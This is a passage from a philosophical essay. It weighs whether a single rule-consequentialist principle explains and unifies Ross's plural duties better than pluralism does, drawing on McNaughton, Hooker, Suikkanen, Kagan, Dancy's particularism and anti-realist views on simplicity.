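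In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter (2023) built a different model to study whole communities. They guaranteed that every individual would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how people could deliberate, but the community still rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

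## Whether one principle behind many duties explains anything

Defenders of M usually claim that it is simpler than P and also explains P's duties. P implies that Priya should have kept her promise, but it doesn't explain why promises count. On M, they count because a code with a rule about promises would do the most good if nearly everyone internalised it. Some pluralists reply that the duties need no explanation, and others reply that M's principle doesn't explain them.

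### Ross's list and the charge that it is a heap

Moral philosophers in the last century, including Rawls, gave Ross's list of duties little attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, many now treat his view as a serious contender. David McNaughton's *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996) answers two common complaints about it. One is that nothing explains why some duties are on the list and others aren't, so people who disagree about the list can only exchange intuitions. The other is that Ross refuses to rank the duties, so his theory gives no guidance when they conflict.

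In reply to the complaint about the list, McNaughton points out that Ross worked hard to shorten it by deriving many familiar duties from more basic ones. For example, citizens should obey the law out of gratitude for what the state has given them, because they implicitly promise to obey by staying in the country, and because laws do a lot of good. Under a very bad government the last reason disappears and the duty weakens. Lying is usually wrong because it harms people and because anyone who joins a conversation implicitly promises to express their real opinions. McNaughton adds that when a parent plays the card game Cheat with her children, neither reason seems to apply, so there may be no moral reason against lying.

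Ross also asked whether the basic duties were really basic, and removed two of them.

| Duty | What it rests on | Ross's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, or something like one | Basic |
| Reparation | A wrong that one has done | Basic |
| Gratitude | Help that one has received | Basic |
| Non-maleficence | The injury an act would cause | Basic |
| Beneficence | The fact that one could make others better off | Basic |
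| Justice | Benefits and burdens that don't match what people deserve | Part of beneficence |
| Self-improvement | The fact that one could better oneself | Part of beneficence |

A shorter list of duties also weakens Zhao's argument from coincidence. With 20 candidate features, seven independent duties gave a ratio of 6.4 in favour of monism, but five give only 1.6.

Anyone who wants to change Ross's list can argue that one of its duties derives from another, or that a missing duty can't be derived from those already there. People can debate such claims without simply reporting their intuitions. McNaughton concludes that Ross, like the utilitarians, was trying to explain morality with as few principles as possible, and that he disagreed with them only about how many are needed. A theory with several basic principles can still be a system, as Euclid's geometry is with its five axioms.

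McNaughton looked for further connections among the basic duties but found few. Most of them rest on an existing relationship, such as that between a person who makes a promise and the one who receives it, but we can also have a duty to help strangers. He left open whether we could infer all the duties from a common theoretical basis, and whether they would still be distinct if we did. Berys Gaut's *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism* (1999) answers Hooker's version of the complaint by suggesting that a shared procedure for justifying duties could connect them without a further principle.

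Ross thought that the basic duties needed no proof. In a passage that Zhao quotes, he compares them to mathematical axioms, which are self-evident to anyone who is mature enough and has thought about them carefully. McNaughton notes that monists as well as pluralists in Ross's day expected basic principles to be self-evident, because there was nothing more basic from which to infer them. It may be self-evident that we should promote well-being when nothing else is at stake, but P already includes a duty to help. It is not self-evident that an act is wrong if and only if the best code forbids it, so M's defender has to support that principle in some other way.

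The complaint about ranking is harder to answer. McNaughton argues that Ross can explain some verdicts without ranking the duties. Suppose a man could take a stranger's medicine to treat one other person who is just as sick. Either way one person recovers, so the duty to do good favours neither option, and the duty not to harm settles the matter. But in the case in our table, the medicine would treat two people. The duty to do good now favours taking it, so the duty not to harm has to outweigh that duty. Ross held that the duty not to harm is generally more binding. McNaughton suggests that some harms, such as killing an innocent child, might be so serious that no amount of good could outweigh them. On either view, the pluralist relies on judgment to set the weights.

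### Hooker's argument and the demon

Hooker thinks M's principle can explain both the duties and their weights. In a 1996 article (abstract on PhilPeople), he accepted that the usual tests for moral theories make Ross-style pluralism look extremely attractive, but argued that rule-consequentialism looks even better if it matches our convictions equally well. The best code has rules much like Ross's duties, and M's principle gives them all the same justification. We can also use the principle to settle a dispute about a duty, by asking what would happen if nearly everyone accepted that duty.

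This argument uses unity to break a tie, so it fails if there is no tie. Suikkanen, in *A Dilemma for Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that there is none. He asks which code applies when circumstances change. Suppose a demon interferes whenever anyone keeps a promise, leaving the person it was made to slightly worse off than if the promise had been broken. If the best code for our present world still applies, people must keep promises that benefit nobody. The rule to prevent disaster doesn't release them, because the losses are small. Suikkanen thinks breaking promises would no longer be wrong in that situation.

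M's defender could say instead that new circumstances require a new code. But suppose an angel compensates everyone whom a sadist hurts for pleasure, so that the victims end up slightly better off. The best code for that world would permit sadism, which still seems wrong.

P handles the demon better, because the duty not to harm can outweigh a promise that has become harmful. To condemn the sadist, Suikkanen allows the pluralist to add another duty, about aiming at one's own pleasure. This lengthens the list, and repairs of this sort can lead to overfitting. A defender of M might also doubt that our verdicts about demons are good evidence. The verdict about the sadist is harder to dismiss, since most people would be very confident of it. M and P might still agree on every case likely to arise, but a principle meant to be the true criterion of wrongness should also give the right answer about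 the angel's world.

### Whether the principle is an idle wheel

Other critics deny that Hooker's principle would add anything even if it fitted our judgments perfectly. In *Why One Basic Principle?*, Brand-Ballard (2007) replies to three of them: Philip Stratton-Lake, Phillip Montague and Alan Thomas.

Stratton-Lake objected that it is circular to justify our duties by the principle M, because Hooker's evidence for M is that it yields duties we already accept.

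However, Stratton-Lake points out in *Recalcitrant Pluralism* that the order in which we come to know things can differ from the order in which they explain one another. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever, even though the infection explains the fever. A defender of M can likewise say that our duties are evidence for M and that M explains them. The charge of circularity works only against someone who offers M as a further reason to believe that we should keep our promises.

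Montague objected that we are surer of the duties than of any theory about them. If M turned out to allow Priya to stay in and watch her film, we would give up M and go on believing that we should keep promises. But people have always been surer that things fall than of any theory of gravity, and such a theory can still explain why they fall. Still, if we are always surer of the duties than of M, its defender can't use M to overturn one of them.

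According to Thomas, the principle M is an idle wheel. If we accept M because it matches our duties, adjust it whenever it doesn't, and never revise a duty because of it, we could drop M without changing any of our verdicts.

Suikkanen raises a similar worry about how M settles conflicts between its rules. If its defenders consult their moral convictions to decide which rule is stronger, M contributes nothing to the answer. He describes a way to avoid this. People who internalise a code become motivated to follow each rule to a certain degree. For example, they might be more reluctant to break a promise than to cause a slight harm. The best code is the one whose motivations would do the most good, and when its rules conflict, the wrong act is the one that people with those motivations would avoid.

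On this version, M does help explain our duties, because its answers depend on facts about psychology. But those answers can now differ from ours. People with the best motivations for our world would go on keeping promises after the demon arrived, which is the verdict Suikkanen rejects. So the more M explains, the less certain its defender can be that it ties with P.

### The reply from practical advantages

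Brand-Ballard defends Hooker's principle by pointing to its practical advantages. He thinks critics overlook these advantages because they appear mainly when we decide whether our basic duties support a derivative duty.

The duty to obey a very bad government illustrates this. A follower of Ross would find that beneficence no longer supports obedience, though gratitude may support it a little and the implicit promise may still hold. She then has to judge whether these are enough. A follower of Hooker only has to ask whether a code that required people to obey such governments would do more good than one that didn't.

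Pluralists claim, against particularists, that general duties have advantages over judging each case without them. Brand-Ballard argues that this makes it awkward for pluralists to dismiss the similar advantages that one principle may have over several duties.

The comparison shows that pluralists can't treat every such advantage as irrelevant, but the advantages may differ greatly in size. Five duties are far easier to learn than a separate verdict for every possible case. Going from five duties to one principle saves much less effort, and applying the principle may take more effort than it saves. To answer the question about bad governments, we would have to predict how populations would behave over several generations. Two followers of Hooker could easily disagree about that, and each might be tempted to make the prediction that supports the verdict she already favours.

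Brand-Ballard's argument would be stronger with evidence that people who start from one basic principle reach better or more consistent decisions about derivative duties. The argument has no force against a pluralist who believes in general duties because they seem self-evident rather than because they are useful. Even if M is easier to use, it doesn't follow that M explains why we have the duties on Ross's list.

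### Distinctions that nothing explains

In *The Limits of Morality* (1991), Shelly Kagan gave a different reason to look for something behind our duties. He objected to "dangling distinctions", which we treat as morally important although no more general distinction explains why they matter. In his example, a slaveholder wants to know when a gentleman has to help someone who is being whipped, and finds that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions. Kagan says this match isn't enough to justify the distinction.

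P contains a dangling distinction, since it holds that harming someone is ordinarily worse than failing to help them but doesn't explain why. Kagan thinks nothing could explain the similar distinction between doing harm and allowing it, so we should give it up. Letting a person drown would then be as bad as drowning them. He uses this to argue for a form of consequentialism that always requires us to bring about the best results.

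M's defender can accept Kagan's demand for an explanation without following him that far. On her view, the distinction between harming and helping matters because a code with a separate rule against harming would do more good. This explanation may appeal to someone who agrees with P about harming and helping but wants to know why P is right.

Zhao makes three objections to Kagan's rule. First, most of us still accept many dangling distinctions after thinking about them, including those between doing and allowing, between friends and strangers, and between ourselves and other people. Second, we tend to think that these distinctions need no justification. Third, anyone who objects to them simply because they dangle may already be assuming that moral theories should be simple or deep.

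Zhao also doubts that we are surer of Kagan's rule than of the judgments it would overturn. Most people would find it easier to give up the rule than the judgment that a person who lets someone drown is callous or cowardly, while a person who drowns someone is a monster.

His last objection is that some distinction has to dangle because, as Kagan admits, justifications come to an end somewhere. Nothing explains Kagan's own distinction between doing the most good and doing less, or M's claim that we should test a code by what would happen if nearly everyone internalised it. Once we allow one dangling distinction, we need a reason to think that fewer are better, and any such reason looks very much like an appeal to simplicity.

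Zhao considers whether the rule could rest on fairness, which requires us to treat like cases alike. If we blame Tom for breaking a promise, we should blame Jane equally for doing the same thing in the same circumstances. But P already requires this, since it applies the same duties and weights to everyone. So this kind of fairness gives us no reason to prefer M.

The slaveholder example is persuasive mainly because we are certain that his conclusion is wrong. Suppose he said that superior people owe nothing to inferior people, and that skin colour shows who is superior. His distinction would no longer dangle, but it would be just as bad. We have better reasons to reject it, including that it serves his interests and rests on false beliefs about other people. A dangling distinction may be a reason to look for such errors, but it isn't an error in itself.

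### What moral principles explain

M's defender assumes that a moral principle can explain why acts are wrong. Suppose someone asks why Priya's act was wrong, and we answer that she broke a promise in order to watch a film. Is a principle against breaking promises also part of the explanation?

Berker (2019), in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that a moral principle doesn't help explain why particular acts are wrong. The principle might only specify which acts are wrong in every possible situation. It would then guarantee that acts of a certain kind are wrong, but a guarantee needn't be an explanation. Your knowing that it is raining guarantees that it is raining, for example, but doesn't explain the rain. Alternatively, the principle might specify what makes acts wrong, such as breaking a promise. But then, according to the principle itself, the broken promise explains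 why the act is wrong, and the principle isn't needed as a further part of the explanation.

Robinson's *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* (2008) also denies that generalisations can do everything we expect of moral principles, such as explaining the necessary connection between an obligation and the reason for it. But Robinson concludes that moral principles must be more than generalisations.

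*The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations* (Risberg and Fogal 2020) defends the view that principles help explain particular moral facts. Gideon Rosen also gives moral laws this role. On such a view, Priya's act was wrong partly because she broke a promise and partly because of a general principle. Similarly, we might say that a cup fell partly because someone dropped it and partly because of the law of gravity.

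Risberg and Fogal argue that their view makes the best sense of supervenience, the claim that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If the same principles apply everywhere, two acts alike in every other respect will have the same moral status. The view also seems to fit how people talk, since it would be odd to say that Priya acted wrongly because she broke a promise, but that there is nothing wrong with breaking promises. Berker could reply that this is odd only because the two claims conflict, and that the conflict doesn't show that the principle made her act wrong.

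The value of unification depends partly on whether Risberg and Fogal are right. If they are, P's principles all help explain moral facts, and nothing explains the principles. M could derive them from a single principle, which would leave fewer unexplained facts. Friedman had this kind of progress in mind when he connected unification with understanding.

If Berker is right, replacing several principles with one doesn't by itself reduce the number of things that make acts wrong. But M and P would still differ on what those things are. M implies that Priya's act was wrong because the best code forbids it, while P implies that it was wrong because she broke a promise. So M could still unify our duties, as long as being forbidden by the best code is what makes acts wrong.

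### Promises and the reasons people act on

Stratton-Lake proposes a test for claims of this kind. He thinks that whatever explains why you ought to do something should also be a reason for you to do it, motivate a good person to do it, and be a reason for anyone you wrong by not doing it to resent you. Ross's duties pass this test easily. Priya's promise explains why she ought to drive her colleague to the station, gives her a reason to do so, and would motivate her if she were a better person. It also gives the colleague a reason to resent her when she doesn't turn up.

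Stratton-Lake applies the test to a case from the philosopher H. A. Prichard. A landslide destroys a village and injures everyone but one man, who can find food and shelter for only one person. Each would benefit equally from his help. Prichard thought the man had a stronger duty to help his father than to help a stranger, and that utilitarians couldn't explain this. Robert Shaver replied that they could, by counting a son's help to his father as good in itself. Helping the father would then produce the best results.

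Stratton-Lake thinks that appealing to the best outcome may give the right verdict, but for the wrong reason. A good son would help his father because he is his father, not because it would make the world better. If he helped a stranger instead, his father would resent being neglected. Anyone could disapprove of the son for failing to bring about the best outcome, but that doesn't explain why he has wronged his father in particular.

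M seems to have a similar difficulty. Priya's colleague resents her because she had promised him a lift, and he would be surprised to hear that his complaint was about the effects of a code on future generations. Stratton-Lake accepts that, other things being equal, a theory with one basic principle is better than one with several because it is simpler, but he argues that this gain may lead to complications elsewhere. For P, a single fact about the promise plays all four roles, whereas M may need one fact to explain why the act was wrong and another to explain what a good person would care about.

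M's defender could distinguish explaining why a particular act was wrong from explaining why acts of that kind are wrong in general. Pekka Väyrynen notes in *Varieties of Normative Explanation* that we may want either explanation, and that the two might work differently. M could explain only why promises count, and leave P's explanation of Priya's act as it is.

Games often work like this. The offside rule exists to make football a better game, but neither the referee nor the teams have to think about that. The referee gives a free kick because a player was offside, and if he didn't, the other team would be annoyed for the same reason.

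Stratton-Lake doubts that people could think about morality in this way. He thinks that if we believe promises matter only because of some further good, we can't also care about keeping them for their own sake. The football example suggests he is too pessimistic about motivation. But footballers follow the offside rule because they have agreed to play the game, and a father's claim on his son doesn't seem to depend on any such agreement. If the son learned that a rule about helping parents did no good overall, he would probably still think he should help his father.

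The pluralist can explain things without an exceptionless principle. Leibowitz argues in *Scientific Explanation and Moral Explanation* that scientists and others often give good explanations that aren't deductions, and that moral explanations needn't rest on exceptionless principles either. P can therefore explain why Priya's act was wrong by citing her promise and the lack of any good reason to break it.

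P still doesn't explain why promises count. The pluralist can say that nothing explains this, just as M's defender eventually has to say about her own principle. M would then leave one basic principle unexplained, where P leaves three duties. But this improves our understanding only if promises, harm and help matter because of what shared rules about them achieve. If the son is right that his father's claim doesn't depend on any such benefit, M's unified explanation of our duties is false.

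## The particularist reply that morality has no simple pattern

According to P, a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something weightier opposes it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, doubts that any feature of an act has to matter the same way in every case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.

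Dancy begins with reasons that have nothing to do with morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and no reason at all to believe it is red. Reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life, it can be a reason to do it. Dancy thinks it would be strange if moral reasons alone were more regular.

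### The sadist's pleasure

Suppose a theory gives every unit of pain a weight of −1 and every unit of pleasure a fixed weight, w, and adds up the results. If a child's pleasure at a birthday party makes the party better, w must be positive. A sadist causes 10 units of pain and gets 4 units of pleasure from it, so his act scores −10 + 4w, compared with −10 if he had felt no pleasure. A positive w therefore implies that his enjoyment makes the act less bad. Most people think it makes the act worse, which requires a negative w. No value of w fits both judgments, and giving pain more weight doesn't help, because it lowers both of the sadist's scores by the same amount.

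A defender of fixed weights could reply that we are condemning the sadist's character, not his act. But imagine a bystander who can't stop the torture but could give the sadist a pill that would make him enjoy it more. His character is the same either way. If his pleasure counted in favour of anything, the bystander would have some reason to give him the pill, and it is hard to believe she has any.

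This rules out a fixed weight for pleasure, but other features may still have one. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity discusses weak particularism, the view that only some features can count for an act in one case and against it in another. The enjoyment of cruelty might always count against an act, in which case the moral weight of pleasure varies in a regular way.

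Followers of Ross can accept some variation too. In the game of Cheat, an example from *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, lying doesn't count against an act, because the basic duties that usually make it wrong don't apply. Dancy therefore has to find variation in the basic duties themselves. He asks about someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises. P's defender can answer that the old promise and the new one both count, and she has to weigh them. A promise made at gunpoint is harder for P, since it seems to give no reason to keep it.

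### Weights that depend on each other

A theorist can give up fixed weights without giving up principles. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) attacked the assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each relevant factor. Many ordinary things aren't additive in this sense. *The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant players who don't, and tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

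Kagan criticized a common way of arguing in ethics. A philosopher describes two cases alike except for one factor, such as whether someone causes a harm or merely allows it. If the two acts seem equally bad, she concludes that the factor doesn't matter in itself. Suppose an attacker is about to kill you, and you can save yourself either by pushing him into a pit or by not warning him that he is about to step into it. Both seem permissible. Even so, pushing an innocent man into a pit may be worse than failing to warn him, because causing harm may matter more when the victim is innocent.

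We can handle the sadist by multiplying each unit of pleasure by +1 if its source is innocent and by −1 if its source is someone else's suffering. The child's pleasure still makes the party better by 5, while the sadist's pleasure lowers his score from −10 to −14. The principle is slightly longer than before, but still general and fairly simple.

A theory that allows more of these interactions can quickly become complicated. If every combination of features can have its own weight, three features need 7 weights, five need 31 and ten need 1,023. A theory probably needs only a few of these weights, but the Akaike penalty applies to each one, so a theorist would need many verdicts to justify a long list.

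Wolfgang Schwarz points out that we can always restore addition by making the basic items more specific. Someone who wants to be rich and wants to be famous, but doesn't want to be both, can add "not being both" to the list of things she ultimately wants. Similarly, we could list innocent pleasure and cruel pleasure separately, giving the first a positive weight and the second a negative one. In the extreme case, each complete description of a situation would be a separate item with its own value. That would be like a version of C that covered every possible case. Schwarz doubts that most value systems are like this.

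### Breaking a tie between two distortions

Suppose there is no pattern, and nothing general determines how much a promise matters from one case to the next. Then M and P both misdescribe what makes acts wrong, even though they match the six verdicts. If we choose M because it has fewer basic principles, we are only choosing the simpler of two false theories. Ross put loyalty to the facts first but could still use simplicity to break ties. Someone who thinks there is no pattern can't accept even this use of simplicity, because breaking a tie is pointless unless one of the tied theories might be true.

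A simple theory could still be useful for prediction because it is less likely to overfit, but this doesn't make it a correct account of why acts are wrong. Dancy adds that people who rely on their principles to judge every case will misjudge how much its features matter.

Dancy's argument from holism doesn't show that morality has no pattern, because a code can include a rule about promises that doesn't apply to promises made at gunpoint. The argument also doesn't apply directly to M, because M doesn't imply that any feature always counts on the same side. Dancy's main objection to theories with several exceptionless principles is that such principles can't conflict, which leaves no room for reasons on both sides of a case. He accepts that a theory with only one principle has no such conflicts to account for, and objects to it only by claiming that more than one kind of thing matters. Pluralists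 already hold that view, so holism adds nothing to the case against M here.

### Principles that state their own conditions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in 2006 that holism is compatible with principles even for features that count in favour of some acts and against others. Holism implies that whether a feature is a reason depends on the context, but not that this dependence is irregular. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), gives the example of a theory on which goodness is the same thing as non-malicious pleasure. On this theory, pleasure counts in favour of some acts and not others, depending on whether it is malicious. McKeever and Ridge read Kant in a similar way. Someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if it is consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

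Dancy had already argued in 2004 that even if holism allowed such principles, they would be "cosmic accidents". Whether this is right depends on why the principles hold. If goodness just is non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that all non-malicious pleasures are good. And if an act is wrong because the best code forbids it, M's principle isn't an accident either.

Dancy also objects to adding conditions to a principle to rule out exceptions. Suppose we start with the principle that a promise is a reason to do what one promised, then add that the act must not be immoral and that the promise must not be made under duress. Dancy thinks the result guarantees that there is a reason somewhere within it, but isn't itself a reason. If someone promises to drive a colleague to the station, the absence of duress is an "enabling condition", which allows the promise to count in favour of the drive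 but is not itself a reason for it.

This is a fair point about what we should call a reason, but a moral theory also has to specify when something is a reason, and a principle with all its conditions stated would do that. The objection is more serious for anyone who hoped the principle would be simple. Dancy sees no obvious limit to the number of conditions, except that people eventually run out of counterexamples. A principle that grows like this looks like the ever-longer definitions of knowledge that Williamson regards as overfitting.

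McKeever and Ridge argue that wise people can judge reliably in a full range of new circumstances only because finitely many features can be reasons, and finitely many conditions affect those reasons in regular ways. In *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), Leibowitz rejects this argument and explains how someone can know that a particular act is right without knowing a principle. Leibowitz treats moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in utterly new ones. This seems a more realistic description of wise people. It weakens the case for principles without exceptions, but a skill that works in most new cases still suggests that morality has a good deal of regularity.

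### Learning from a limited number of cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith developed an argument from learning in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start with how our judgments change as we learn more non-moral facts. For example, we hear that a woman broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she acted rightly. When we later learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original judgment.

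Both sides usually accept supervenience, so in principle we could list every possible right act in non-moral terms. But neither side counts this list as a principle, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be a pattern, because each of us learned the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can now apply it to new cases. They think this would be impossible if the examples had nothing in common for us to pick up.

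The argument makes it hard to believe that morality has no pattern at all, but it doesn't show that the pattern is short. Suppose that 50 yes-or-no features can matter to whether an act is right. They allow about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, far too many for anyone to memorise, so a person who judges new cases well must be using something more compact than a list. A rule with 10,000 conditions would be far more compact, but it wouldn't be simple. People can learn complicated patterns without being able to state them. Native speakers often notice at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few could write down the rules of their language.

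Dancy compares moral knowledge with knowing the word "and". The word joins two claims in some sentences, but it works differently in "two and two make four" and in "And what do you think you are doing?" He thinks competent speakers know a range of uses with no common core, and experienced moral judges likewise know a range of ways in which cruelty, for example, can matter. He calls this manageable complexity. But if the range is small enough to learn and regular enough to extend to new cases, Jackson, Pettit and Smith could call it a pattern too. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone could state the pattern as a principle, and how long that principle would be.

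### Patterns that only moral words can describe

The pattern might also be impossible to state without moral words. A beating, a joke about someone's stammer and a refusal to answer a letter can all be cruel. John McDowell argued in 1981 that however many cruel acts we describe in non-moral terms, there may be no non-moral way to group just those acts together. We may need to understand cruelty to see what they have in common. Philosophers call this idea "shapelessness".

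Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, separates a weak version of the idea from a strong one. On the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a non-moral pattern, though further moral inquiry might discover one. On the strong version, no such pattern exists. Only the strong version would rule out every short non-moral description of right and wrong, and the strong version isn't true merely because a pattern is too complicated for us to state. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it.

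In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends shapelessness against another argument from Jackson, Pettit and Smith, about how the use of a predicate depends on the nature of the things it describes. He concludes that the argument isn't compelling and that particularism remains viable. Väyrynen doubts that so much depends on shapelessness, since many non-moral words may be shapeless too. It may be impossible, for example, to say in purely non-psychological terms what all pains have in common, but this doesn't prevent pains from being physical events.

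Even strong shapelessness would be compatible with simple moral principles. "Do not be cruel" could be short and true even if nobody could translate it into morally neutral language. P's "harm" and M's "well-being" are arguably also evaluative, so shapelessness doesn't refute either theory. It would count against a utilitarian who claimed to define rightness in purely non-moral terms. It would also make the problem of vocabulary worse, since there would be no morally neutral words for comparing the lengths of theories.

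Dancy must also show that the features we name with moral words, such as "considerate" and "cruel", can vary in whether they count for or against an act. He gives the example of wiping a torturer's brow, which may be considerate but is no better for that. He also thinks a cruel response is sometimes exactly what a situation calls for. The torturer example is more convincing than the claim about cruelty. Rebecca Stangl's view would explain the difference. She argues that an act's virtues can count for or against it, while its vices always count against it. If she is right, a fairly short list of vices would give us some principles about what always counts against an act.

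### Three claims about principles

Particularists have made at least three claims that people often confuse: that there are no true moral principles, that the true principles are complex, and that we should not reason from principles. Each claim affects the choice among M, P and C differently.

If there are no true principles, M and P are both false, and it doesn't matter which is simpler. Every verdict in C may be true, but C implies nothing about what to do in a seventh case. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that particularists who go this far can't explain what a reason is. They deny that any finite rule determines when a feature is a reason or how reasons combine into a verdict. On P, a promise counts in favour of an act by adding something to the case for it. Without any rule for combining reasons, it is unclear what "counts in favour" means. Berker thinks that accepting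 such a rule would commit particularists to many exceptionless principles.

Dancy's more cautious view is that some principles may be true but moral thought doesn't depend on them. This leaves open whether M or P is true. It implies only that we can judge Priya's act correctly without first finding out.

Neither holism nor the claim that the true principles are complex implies the other. A feature that depends on context can have a short description, such as "non-malicious pleasure", and an endless list of duties could give each duty a fixed weight. Richard Holton has defended an extreme version of the complexity claim, on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

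If the true principles are finite but complex, C would still cover only its six cases, but P may be a reasonable first approximation, which we should expect to complicate as we judge more cases. Six verdicts are too few to justify adding many conditions now. M can allow for some complexity, because one short principle can lead to a long code. But the best code has to be teachable, so M would be false if the correct verdicts depended on more conditions than most people could learn.

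The advice not to reason from principles is about how to make decisions, so someone can follow it and still think that M or P is the true criterion of right action. Dancy also allows us to learn from earlier cases, as long as we conclude only that what mattered there might matter here. So although C is hopeless as a theory, Priya could use it as a record of past cases to help her notice what to look for in a new one.

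Whether people should judge case by case depends partly on how they behave when they do. Someone who judges this way can nearly always find some difference between what she wants to do and a plain breach of duty, so she may be tempted to make exceptions for herself. People also need to know what to expect from one another. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* describes Gerry, who is predictable because he accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty, who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Dancy thinks we can rely on people like Patty, just as we rely on people to act sensibly without giving them principles of rationality. But a stranger who knows Gerry's principles can predict what he will do without being as good as Patty at judging cases.

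## Reasons to prefer simple moral theories if there is no moral truth to find

The arguments about coincidence and overfitting depend on there being moral truths for a theory to get right. An anti-realist denies that there are any, so she can't prefer M to P on the grounds that M is more likely to be true. Nor can she treat her considered judgments as evidence of moral facts. Fit with those judgments still matters to her, because they express what she cares about. It is less obvious why she should mind whether they follow from one principle or twenty.

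In the first of two essays from 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why an anti-realist should bother with principles at all, rather than just do whatever seems reasonable in each case. We avoid overfitting because we want our theories to be true, but that reason doesn't apply if there is no moral truth. Someone who decided case by case would match her own judgments as perfectly as C does, and unlike C, she could also judge a seventh case.

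Zhao doubts that anti-realists have a good reason to prefer simple moral theories. Only realists can use his own argument for simple theories, and he thinks that without it there may be no justification for letting simplicity outweigh large numbers of our judgments. He allows that an anti-realist can still make smaller changes, by looking for connections between her judgments and giving up any judgments that turn out to depend on distinctions she doesn't endorse.

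### Keeping the argument from probability

Quasi-realists, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, are non-cognitivists who want to keep talking about moral truth. They use a minimal notion of truth, on which "it is true that promise-breaking is wrong" means no more than "promise-breaking is wrong".

This might let them restate the argument from coincidence without mentioning moral facts. A quasi-realist could ask how confident she should be that it is wrong to injure people, to break promises and so on, first given monism and then given pluralism. In the earlier example with seven duties and 20 candidate features, her answers would have to be 1/20 and 1/128.

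It is hard to say what these numbers would measure. Michael Smith pointed out that disapproval varies only in strength, and that its strength already represents how wrong we think an act is, which leaves nothing to represent how confident we are. Yet a person can be certain that it is slightly wrong to be late for lunch, and only fairly confident that it is very wrong to eat meat. Nicholas Makins has suggested that her confidence depends on how mixed her feelings are. On his account, she disapproves of lateness mildly but wholeheartedly, and of eating meat strongly but with some ambivalence.

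Zhao thinks that even if Makins is right, it is unclear whether his account covers conditional confidence, which the argument needs. Asking how ambivalent the person would be about promise-breaking if she came to accept pluralism is different from asking how confident she is about it conditional on pluralism. For example, you can be sure that if your friends are secretly planning a party for you, you don't suspect it, even though you would suspect it if you came to believe they were planning one. Zhao also sees no reason why ambivalence should follow the rules of probability and shift by exactly the ratio that Bayes's rule requires.

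He doesn't claim that these problems are insoluble, since quasi-realists have explained much of the moral talk that once seemed to require realism. The difficulty also arises outside the debate about simplicity. *Realism and Rationality* finds a similar tension in people who call themselves anti-realists but take a strong interest in normative uncertainty, which philosophers usually understand as uncertainty about normative facts.

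Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can copy many of the quasi-realists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If so, it would be odd if only one group could treat simplicity as a sign of truth, though perhaps neither can. A quasi-realist who could use the argument from simplicity to truth would also face its other problems, including how to choose the prior probabilities.

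### Ease of use

An anti-realist could look for practical reasons to prefer simple theories. Bas van Fraassen took this approach in the philosophy of science. He held that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not a reason to think it true.

Ordinary moral thinking looks untidy. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt he ought to join the French resistance and also felt he ought to stay home with his mother, and neither duty seemed to outweigh the other. People also tend to regard a policy as safe if they hear it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and as risky if they hear it has a 10 per cent chance of failure.

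Zhao replies that most everyday moral judgments take no effort. Nobody needs a theory to see that Priya shouldn't break her promise for the sake of a film. The mental process behind such judgments may be extremely complicated, but we don't have to understand it to use it. For example, most people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, though philosophers still disagree about why. Applying a simple theory can take far more work, which is why utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have recommended rules of thumb.

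This reply is less convincing for unfamiliar cases and hard choices, where we might want a theory's help. But it isn't clear that a simple theory helps much there either. To apply M, Sartre's student would have to work out which rules about mothers and wars would do the most good over many generations. Applying P would only confirm that both duties count.

Zhao also objects that convenience is the wrong kind of reason for a moral belief. Someone who thinks it is permissible to kill one person to save five can't justify that belief by saying that the theory behind it is easy to use. The objection has much less force if M and P agree on every verdict, because choosing M for convenience then doesn't change what anyone may do to others.

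The lack of an exchange rate is a more serious problem when we trade off fit for simplicity. The theory "nothing is wrong" is three words long, has no weights or exceptions, and matches three of the six verdicts in our table. No theory could be easier to use, so if convenience can outweigh fit, we need to know why the judge should stop at M rather than adopt this theory. Error theorists accept something like "nothing is wrong", but Zhao points out that they don't accept it for its simplicity. They accept it because they think moral language falsely presupposes, for instance, that some reasons bind us whatever we want.

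### A personal wish for unity

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wasn't a realist, gave a more personal reason for seeking general principles. He traced his search to "my wish to be whole and interconnected in my person", which led him to want to understand some of his attitudes as parts or results of more general ones.

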